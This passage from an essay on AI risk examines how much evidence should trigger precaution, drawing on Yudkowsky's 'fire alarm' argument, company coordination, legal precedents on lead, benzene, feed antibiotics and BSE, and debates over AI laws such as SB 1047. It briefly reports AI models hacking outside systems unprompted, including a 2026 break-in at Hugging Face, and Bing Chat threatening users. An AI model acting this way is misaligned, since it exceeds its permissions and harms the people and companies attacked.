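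The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their worry while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm and takes it as evidence that nothing is wrong. Other people's calm is good evidence of safety only if they know something about the danger, and here nobody did.

Explanations differ for why some students did not report the smoke. Afterwards, those students said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. If they were right about their own reasons, the others' calm had changed what they believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, thinks they were mainly afraid of looking foolish. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he points out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. He argues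 that people who hesitate over the smoke will still leave when an alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone has heard it and nobody will laugh at them for leaving. Practice may also explain the difference, since people have rehearsed leaving at the sound of an alarm since childhood, but most have never rehearsed responding to smoke under a door.

The experiment involved students who had a few minutes to decide. Governments and AI companies have months, specialists and written procedures, so the same percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. But the AI industry does provide an example of misleading calm. In November 2026, companies that had already halted their research on cryptography looked to outsiders much like companies that had found nothing.

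### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Yudkowsky used the experiment to argue that no event will serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was close, but thought people would always be able to dispute them.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why people may not recognise that AGI is near. Even the inventors of a technology often cannot tell that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Each success also tends to make the task look easier in hindsight. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess did not need general intelligence. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it with current tools, or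 once their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this would happen only at the very end, if at all.

He also doubted that there was much basis for confident predictions that AGI was far off. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. One named a test of language understanding on which the best systems were scoring 50% to 60%, and said none would reach 80% within the two years. Within months a new system reached about 70%.

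False alarms can make later warnings harder to raise. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The idea is that the first people to raise an alarm do so on weak evidence, and others then get used to dismissing it. Researchers have already seen worrying behaviour in weak and harmless systems, so stronger examples may not shock them.

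Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that groups do not usually need such an alarm to escape danger. She did not take a side on whether AI would have one. No single moment made it acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons, but governments took precautions against all three. Surveys, public statements by respected people and accumulating evidence can each partly replace an alarm. She also suggested that people might build alarms on purpose, since much of an alarm's effectiveness comes from social arrangements.

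Events since then support parts of both arguments. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have been an alarm if people had agreed in advance that human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not agreed, and no emergency response followed when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was closer to the warning many had imagined, since AI models had attacked another company without anyone telling them to. Nearly five months later, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

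Yet governments and companies did act without an alarm, although some people think the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 partly served as one. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged at Bletchley Park that AI could do catastrophic harm. Safety institutes, the EU's AI Act and the companies' own safety policies followed. This looks more like the gradual accumulation Grace describes than like a group of people sitting still in a smoky room. But most of these steps required far less sacrifice than halting development would have, and the companies went on building stronger models.

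Fear of embarrassment explains the delay in acting less well than it did in 2017. By late 2026, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation could tell a public audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Since development continues even when people can say this openly, other obstacles must be delaying action.

### Waiting for rivals to move

Competition is one reason institutions wait. Suppose two companies each think there is a 20% chance that their next models will be dangerous, and that if either goes ahead with a dangerous model, both lose 40. If both go ahead, each expects to lose 8. If both pause, each loses only 2 from delayed sales. A company that pauses alone loses 10 in business and still expects to lose 8 because its rival has gone ahead.

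Both companies would prefer a joint pause, but neither should pause if it expects the other to continue. A public announcement can help even if it tells them nothing new about the danger, because each company learns that the other has heard it too and may be ready to pause. Public confirmation then works like Yudkowsky's fire alarm. Private proof is less useful because a company that has it doesn't know what its rival knows.

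The result also depends on how much a company could gain by continuing while its rival paused. If the extra customers were worth less than 6, each company would keep to a joint pause as long as the other did. If they were worth 10, each would be tempted to break the pause unless evidence raised its credence above 30%. If they were worth more than 38, even certainty would not remove the temptation, and the companies would need a law or an enforceable agreement.

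Direct evidence shows that AI companies think about rivals in this way. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It is harder to show that shared confirmation would make companies stop. The closest case is the halt in AI research on cryptography in late 2026. All three companies stopped after the NSA asked them to, without any public confirmation, so a government agency speaking to each company can apparently substitute for a public announcement.

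The halt covered one narrow field, and stopping work on their main models would cost the companies far more. They may also have stopped more out of fear of the government than trust in one another. But if Reuters has the dates right, Anthropic stopped before Google did, so at least one company was willing to stop without waiting for a main rival.

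## How much proof precautionary regulation requires

An official who believes a warning and is willing to take the blame for a false alarm may still have no legal power to act. A regulator that restricts a product usually has to satisfy a court that a statute permits the restriction and that the evidence meets the statute's standard. If the evidence falls short, the court can cancel the rule, and the agency has to start again. The law therefore sets its own evidence threshold, which may be higher or lower than the break-even point. Courts have worked out most of these standards in disputes over pollution, workplace chemicals and food, and people drafting AI statutes face the same choices.

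### Weak and strong forms

The **precautionary principle** is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against serious harm. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not treat gaps in the science "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" (quoted in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, 2000).

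This weak form of the principle rules out unfinished science as a reason to wait. A government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the evidence is too thin. Anyone who accepts the break-even rule already accepts this much, since that rule doesn't require certainty. But the weak form doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two officials can follow it and still disagree about every case.

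A strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its possible harms. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that people who want to carry out an activity should have to prove their case, and that the public should not have to prove the opposite. Strong and weak forms differ most when there is no evidence either way, because a weak form allows a product to be sold until somebody finds a reason for concern, while a strong form requires its maker to show that it is safe before selling it.

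Strong forms of the precautionary principle are already law for some products. In the EU, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to produce evidence of safety before they can sell them, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Regulators may also shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule. Nobody can prove the complete absence of danger, so a strong form amounts to a ban unless it specifies which tests the maker must pass and how well.

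### Leaded petrol

From 1923, American companies added lead to petrol to make engines run more efficiently. By the early 1970s, cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. It was much harder to show that lead from exhausts was hurting anyone, because people also took in lead from food, and many city children swallowed flakes of old lead paint.

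The Clean Air Act allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years. It acted only after a court, in a case brought by an environmental group, gave it 30 days to decide. Ethyl Corporation and other companies then sued.

The challengers won at first. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA needed factual support for finding that exhausts added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population (Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 1975). The full court reheard the case and reversed the result by five votes to four (D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental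 Protection Agency*, 1976).

The majority reasoned that something can be dangerous without causing harm, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. Ethyl replied that the harm must at least be probable, but the judges rejected this too. They held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so either a small risk of great harm or a large risk of lesser harm can qualify. This is close to the break-even rule, though the judges said less about the cost of acting. They did note that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction rather than an immediate ban.

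The EPA had three kinds of evidence. First, it calculated how much airborne lead, on top of the lead in an average diet, would raise an adult's blood to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, the level it treated as a warning sign. The air in parts of large cities already contained that much. Second, population studies showed that, within a city or neighbourhood, people who breathed more lead had more in their blood. Comparisons between cities did not show this, and the agency set them aside because diets varied too much. Third, in two laboratory experiments that took account of diet, volunteers absorbed roughly as much lead from the air as the calculations had predicted.

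No single study was conclusive, and the D.C. Circuit did not require one to be. It allowed the EPA to rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", but not on hunches or wild guesses. This reasoning is sound when the studies have different weaknesses. The calculation could have been wrong about how the body absorbs lead, diet could have distorted the population studies, and the experiments had few subjects. One mistake was unlikely to explain all three results, so together they were much stronger evidence than three population studies would have been.

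The ruling allowed the EPA to act but did not require it to. The judges asked only whether the agency's conclusion had a rational basis, and they said they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. They also noted that another part of the same Act required proof of actual harm before the EPA could list a pollutant for national air standards. They thought it reasonable for Congress to require firmer proof for listing because it was more disruptive, setting off a long series of compulsory plans in every state.

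Later evidence supported the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. US health authorities now flag any child whose level is above 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, less than a tenth of the figure the agency used. The restriction let researchers compare blood lead levels before and after exposure fell. Waiting would probably not have produced such clear evidence, because everyone was breathing lead and researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

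### Benzene

Four years after the Ethyl ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court was stricter with another agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 1978 OSHA had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is used to make petrol, rubber and detergents, and breathing a lot of it causes leukaemia.

Most of the evidence came from much heavier exposure to benzene. Turkish shoemakers who developed leukaemia, for example, had worked in air with 150 to 650 parts per million. At levels below 10 parts per million there was one suggestive study, by Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 would have been expected. But the three had probably worked with other carcinogens, and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposure.

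OSHA relied on a general policy for carcinogens rather than arguing that this study proved a risk at 10 parts per million. Unless someone proved that a safe level existed, the agency assumed there was none and set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate but did not offer its own. It put the initial investment at $266 million, and its figures suggested that the limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

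Five of the nine justices voted to cancel the rule, though they disagreed about why. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the existing limit. He pointed out that industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit if it could presume that each was dangerous at any dose.

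Stevens allowed OSHA to act without certainty and before anyone had died. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require medical checks for workers exposed to less than the limit, to find out whether the limit was too lax.

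"More likely than not" refers to how sure an agency must be that a risk exists, while "one in a thousand" refers to the size of the risk, and confusing the two leads to odd results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 1,000, and it is otherwise harmless. It passes the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a second chemical kills one worker in 100, and it is otherwise harmless. The second chemical seems to fail because it is probably safe, yet on average it would kill five times as many people. An agency could try to avoid this by averaging over its own uncertainty and describing the second chemical as a risk of 3 in 1,000, but a court might not accept that. The agency would also have difficulty meeting the test if it reported that the chemical was probably harmless but possibly very dangerous.

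Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, accused Stevens of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. Congress had told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee suffered serious damage to health. Marshall thought the decision placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The statutes used different words, and the judges in the petrol case applied a more lenient standard of review. The EPA had also estimated how much lead people absorbed and concluded that the risk was significant. Stevens wanted that kind of finding, so the lead rule might have survived his test. OSHA had declined to estimate the risk, and Stevens added that he was not saying what OSHA's evidence could have supported.

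OSHA did the calculations and reinstated the limit in *Benzene* (1987), which set it at 1 part per million from that December. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA now predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, and it did not go lower only because industry could not comply. The predicted risk was ten times the one in Stevens's petrol example.

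*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that benzene exposure above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because it depends on which of three earlier studies one trusts and on how much benzene people breathed. Some of these deaths may have happened even under the stricter rule, since about 370 workers were already exposed to more than the old limit allowed. The court was only partly responsible for the delay, because it never forbade a limit of 1 part per million, and OSHA took seven years to make the finding the court had asked for.

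### Antibiotics in animal feed

The Commission's February 2000 communication tried to set out when European officials could rely on the precautionary principle and what they could do under it. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as possible. If the scientists cannot determine how large the risk is, politicians decide whether society should accept it. They may ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

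The European Commission advised that any measure should be in proportion to the protection sought and comparable with measures for similar, better-understood risks. Officials should weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting, and should consider the views of a minority of scientists if they are reputable. They should also be as open as possible about a decision to wait for more data. An agency that followed this advice could not silently let a warning lapse.

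A case already in court tested these ideas. Farmers fed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Virginiamycin is a streptogramin, one of a family of drugs that doctors use against some human infections. Bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Denmark banned the practice in early 1998, although its own veterinary laboratory admitted there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins.

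*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes what followed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark, and that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence of this transfer, but the committee said the study added nothing. In December 1998 the EU's member governments nevertheless withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, went to court.

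The Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that a government cannot base a precaution on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that has no scientific support. But the government does not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how bad the effects would be. If it had to wait for the harm, the precautionary principle would have no purpose. In this case, there was reasonable evidence for each step by which resistance might reach patients, but no measure of how often it happened.

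Pfizer objected that the governments had overruled their own experts. As Segnana explains, the judges replied that scientists advise on the facts, while elected bodies decide which risks are acceptable. But a government that departs from its committee's opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Segnana thinks this is the right division of labour. It leaves governments wide discretion, because once they have assembled respectable scientific evidence, the judges will intervene only over obvious errors.

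Regulators' freedom to act on incomplete evidence has limits. That November the same Court of First Instance cancelled the Commission's decisions to withdraw several anti-obesity drugs. It found that the Commission had exceeded its powers, and that a change in experts' consensus about how well the drugs worked did not justify withdrawing them. The experts had no new data and had only changed how they judged the drugs.

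Who bears the risk during a court case can matter as much as the standard of proof. Pfizer asked for a suspension of the ban until the judgment, but the president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused because economic interests could not outweigh public health. The antibiotic therefore stayed out of feed for the three years the case took. American courts, by contrast, had blocked the benzene rule while they considered it, so workers continued to breathe the higher concentrations.

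The results of the ban are encouraging but incomplete. In Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that was resistant to virginiamycin fell from about two thirds in 1997 to about a third in 2000. It has been much harder to show that any patients benefited.

### Provisional measures and the duty to keep looking

Countries can use health scares as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) therefore requires its members to have scientific evidence for rules on food safety and on animal and plant diseases. Article 5.7 of its agreement on these measures makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. A country may then adopt a provisional measure based on the available information, but it must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

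WTO judges have enforced these duties. Japan required exporters of apples, cherries and other produce to prove for each variety separately that fumigation killed a moth Japan wanted to keep out. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had neither sought information on whether fumigation worked differently on different varieties nor reviewed the rule in time.

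The duty to keep researching a risk addresses a problem that arises whether or not a government has acted. An official who waits for proof may wait forever if nobody is gathering it. A country that has banned an import has little reason to pay for research that might show the ban is unnecessary, especially if its own farmers like the ban. The European Commission interprets "provisional" as depending on scientific progress rather than a date, so a ban can lawfully last as long as the doubt does. But it also says governments should not blame budgets or political priorities for long delays in getting results. One remedy is to make the producer pay for the research, since it has a reason to want the results, though it may also favour a particular result.

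### Mad cow disease

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body that collects information for policymakers, published Late Lessons from Early Warnings, which contains 14 histories of hazards. In most of them, governments had credible warnings long before they acted. In 1898, for example, a British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. The chapter on mad cow disease, by Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, is particularly useful because the British government took precautions early on, but they were not enough.

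Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Within about a year a government epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had concluded that cattle were catching it from feed made with the remains of other animals. He had no direct proof, but feed was the only thing the affected herds seemed to have in common. In July 1988 the government banned feeding such remains to cattle and sheep.

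Nobody knew whether people could catch the disease by eating beef. In February 1989, a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that the risk to humans appeared remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. The break-even rule takes both the likelihood and the severity into account, but ministers mostly repeated that the risk was remote. Still, they went further than Southwood had recommended and in November 1989 banned the brain, spinal cord and other high-risk parts of cattle from human food. These parts were worth little, so the ban was a cheap precaution against a potentially enormous loss.

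But the government kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. People who had so often heard there was no danger had little reason to follow the rules carefully. Slaughterhouses sometimes left pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. Feed mills still used cattle remains in pig and poultry feed, and this contaminated the cattle feed. Some 40,000 animals born after the feed ban developed BSE.

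On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in ten young people. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. Britain challenged the ban, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), ruling that when a risk to health is uncertain, EU institutions may act without waiting until it is fully apparent that the risk is real and serious. The judges in the Pfizer case later relied on this ruling.

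The disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists feared in 1996, and the country slaughtered more than four million cattle. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, since it believed the risk was remote. The inquiry found the government's measures sensible but sometimes late and badly enforced, and called its campaign of reassurance a mistake. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are harsher, putting much of the blame on an agriculture ministry that had to protect both consumers and the beef trade, and that treated the absence of evidence of harm to people as evidence of no harm.

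### Counting false alarms

A collection of hazards that turned out to be real cannot show how often precaution is unnecessary. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this in the agency's second volume, published in 2013, by searching the literature for cases in which someone claimed that regulators had acted against a trivial or nonexistent danger. They found 88 and judged only four to be false alarms. They considered most of the others to be real risks or questions that science had not settled, and in some cases no regulator had acted at all.

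One of the four was swine flu. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain that never spread, and the vaccine appeared to cause a paralysing nerve disorder in a few hundred of them. Another was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer. The FDA tried to ban it in 1977, but Congress required a warning label instead. Congress dropped that requirement in 2000, after researchers found that the process causing tumours in rats did not occur in people.

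Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 complaints, but that share doesn't measure how often precautionary regulations are needless. Measuring that would require checking all such regulations, including dull ones that no critic wrote about. The sample also depends on what critics chose to attack, and they probably favoured famous cases, some of which were famous because the danger was real. Classifying the cases took judgment too. If a risk is still in dispute after decades, a supporter of precaution will see an open question where an opponent sees a false alarm. The review does establish that published lists of regulatory scares are unreliable.

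The swine flu decision may still have been reasonable when officials made it. In early 1976 they had reason to fear a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, and even a small chance of that could justify making a vaccine. Arguably, their mistake was deciding on production and mass vaccination at the same time. They could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

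### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has made the best-known case against the strong form. He argues that it forbids every option, while he accepts the weak form as true but not very informative. If nobody can take a step until they have shown that it is safe, a government cannot approve nuclear power, because it could cause an accident, and cannot refuse it, because the country would burn more coal. Similarly, a ban on a pesticide may leave people exposed to malaria, and a slow drug regulator leaves patients untreated.

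Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry more about a loss than about missing a gain of the same size, and more about dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to trust whatever is natural. So they end up taking precautions against whichever danger is being widely discussed.

The history of petrol after the lead rule partly supports him. As refiners gave up lead, many turned to a substitute called MTBE, which also reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States, according to McGarity's *MTBE* (2019). Congress had partly foreseen the problem and required the EPA, before banning an additive, to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous. But the D.C. Circuit noted that, on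 its face, this duty covered only outright bans, and the EPA had merely limited lead. McGarity counts five occasions when the EPA or Congress could have prevented the MTBE crisis or made it much smaller. On that account, the crisis came from too little precaution about the substitute and is no argument for having kept lead.

Defenders of the principle have several replies to Sunstein, the simplest being that he attacks a version few laws contain. The European rules require officials to compare the drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, so the rules cannot forbid both. This is true, but a principle that requires officials to weigh both sides starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis with an added instruction not to demand certainty.

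Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, defends the strong form of the precautionary principle. He reads it as a rule about who must produce the evidence before a risky product goes on sale, which is how drug and pesticide licensing already works. On his reading, the rule applies to products and not to the regulator's own decisions, so it does not paralyze the regulator. Sachs is right that licensing systems function, but patients still die waiting for good drugs, and those deaths matter just as much even though the rule leaves them out.

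The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a better answer, which is to require consistency. On his view, a precaution is unacceptable if the standard of evidence that justifies it would also justify avoiding it. If weak evidence of harm is enough to restrict lead, then equally weak evidence of equal harm is enough to rule out a substitute for it. This usually leaves some options open, because their dangers are rarely equally serious and equally well supported. When they are, officials have to choose on other grounds.

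Sunstein proposed a narrower principle. When an option could lead to catastrophe and regulators cannot say how likely that is, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that allowing a technology will bring either a gain of 50 or a loss of 1,000, and that restricting it will bring a sure gain of 10. His rule favours restriction if nobody can estimate the chance of the loss. If the chance is known to be 1%, allowing the technology is worth 39.5 on average, which is better than restricting it. At 5%, allowing it is worth minus 2.5 on average, so restriction is better.

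He adds that regulators must still count the cost of the restriction, look for the cheapest way to reduce the danger, and check whether the restriction could cause a catastrophe of its own. Under these conditions, the principle applies to fairly few cases. Officials who think the chance of disaster is between 2% and 5% know enough to do the ordinary calculation at both ends of the range. A regulator that knows nothing about the probability needs some way to exclude merely imagined catastrophes, since anyone can invent a worse one. The Pfizer judgment excludes them by barring regulation based on purely hypothetical risks, which means the principle applies only when there is at least some scientific evidence.

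## How much evidence AI laws require

In the lead and benzene cases, judges had to decide how much evidence a few words in an existing statute required, but legislators drafting AI laws can still choose the wording. Since 2024 they have argued over "evidence-based" AI policy. Everyone accepts the principle, but they disagree about what a government may do before it has the evidence.

### The veto of SB 1047

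In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required a developer to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out large models, although smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wrote that rules for AI had to be based on empirical evidence and science, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Because he objected mostly to the bill's criteria, proof that large models were dangerous would have addressed only part of his complaint.

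Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected in a letter to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. This was true, but the evidence they wanted might not exist until such a disaster had happened.

### The case against a high standard

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is a reply to arguments like Lofgren's. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept the use of evidence, but they argue that the evidence available at any moment is a biased sample, so a government that acts only on well-documented risks will systematically neglect certain dangers.

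One bias in the evidence comes from what companies choose to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Another bias comes from what is easy to measure. Researchers can count the slurs a model produces, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to detect. Dangers without precedent leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986, and the successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight would still have had a 63% chance of completing nine.

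The industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023, and most academic computer scientists have at some time taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare this with the tobacco industry's influence over health research. They quote three calls for caution and ask the reader to guess the source of each. The sources were a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", a physicist who argued against climate policy in 1990, and Lofgren's letter. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

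The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can stall by demanding proof, but not that the people asking for proof about AI are stalling. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI could cause mass casualties, so calling that risk unproven could be a fair description of the science.

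AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in publicizing the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can be open about distant dangers and less open about present ones. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the people with the best evidence had it early and outsiders did not, as one would expect from the tobacco comparison.

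### The case against hasty rules

The opposing worry is that legislators will get the details wrong and nobody will correct them. In the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which used extra computing power when it answered. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, also showed that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A law that, like SB 1047, identified dangerous models by the scale of their training would have begun to miss some of them within months of passing.

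Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as an example of technical decisions persisting after people discover their risks, and argue that safety should therefore be built in early. An opponent of early regulation could cite the same history, since a bad rule may be as hard to remove as a bad protocol. It therefore matters who can change a rule and how fast. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. In California, the legislature would have to amend the state's threshold, although a state agency must recommend changes every year from 2027.

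Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend considering marginal risk, and it is the right measure for many questions. Restricting a chatbot achieves little, for example, if a search engine would give a would-be poisoner the same instructions. But if governments must understand marginal risk before they act, they may need measurements that nobody yet knows how to make.

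In their book AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against, and that governments should avoid making commitments based on such estimates. They are right that the estimates are poor. But a government that does nothing about a danger is treating its probability as too low to justify action, even if it never estimates that probability.

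### Why the evidence arrives slowly

The two sides would disagree less if better evidence were coming soon. Evidence about most hazards builds up gradually as doctors see patients and researchers publish studies. Evidence about AI is harder to gather, partly because the companies hold so much of it and have reasons not to create more. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, since a plaintiff can obtain the documents and read them to a jury. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a case that Ford lost partly because of such documents. If an engineer follows that advice and raises a concern in person instead of by email, a regulator who later demands the company's records will not find it.

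Outsiders have used the strongest models the least. A developer may test a model for months before releasing it, and the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests. Independent researchers usually begin only after the release, when the developer is already working on a successor.

Even people with full access to a model struggle to predict what it will do in the world. Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc". There is no common standard for measuring how much a model helps a person with a real task, and its success on an exam written for humans may be weak evidence of that help. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their own subject, but in the trial that Parry and colleagues studied, AI helped novices in the laboratory less than expected. The trial was closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it was far slower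 and more expensive than the test.

Evidence of a risk can grow quickly without confirming it. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their report in March 2025 and the final version in June. They wrote that in those three months, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons, and that people might lose control of the models. An official waiting for confirmation would have had more reason to worry in June than in March, but neither risk had been confirmed.

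### Laws that first produce evidence

If companies hold the evidence, a government can require them to share it. People on both sides of the dispute have proposed this. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

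Bommasani was also the lead author of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that *Pitfalls* criticises. The article held that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for less committal policies when evidence is weaker. In July 2025 Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety and protecting outside researchers. The California report he helped write, requested by Newsom in the month of the veto, recommends much the same.

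It is still disputed how far such rules can go before they need proof of their own. *Pitfalls* lists 15 aims, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare developers' safety records. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call the cost of accidentally making some companies register "practically negligible". This is plausible for a registration form but less so for an independent audit of every large model. They also admit that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that a democracy should not need protection from the evidence it gathers.

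A reporting law produces evidence only about what companies must report, so the important choice is what triggers the duty to report. If companies must report a danger only after it has hurt someone, the law won't help with dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet.

### The European ladder

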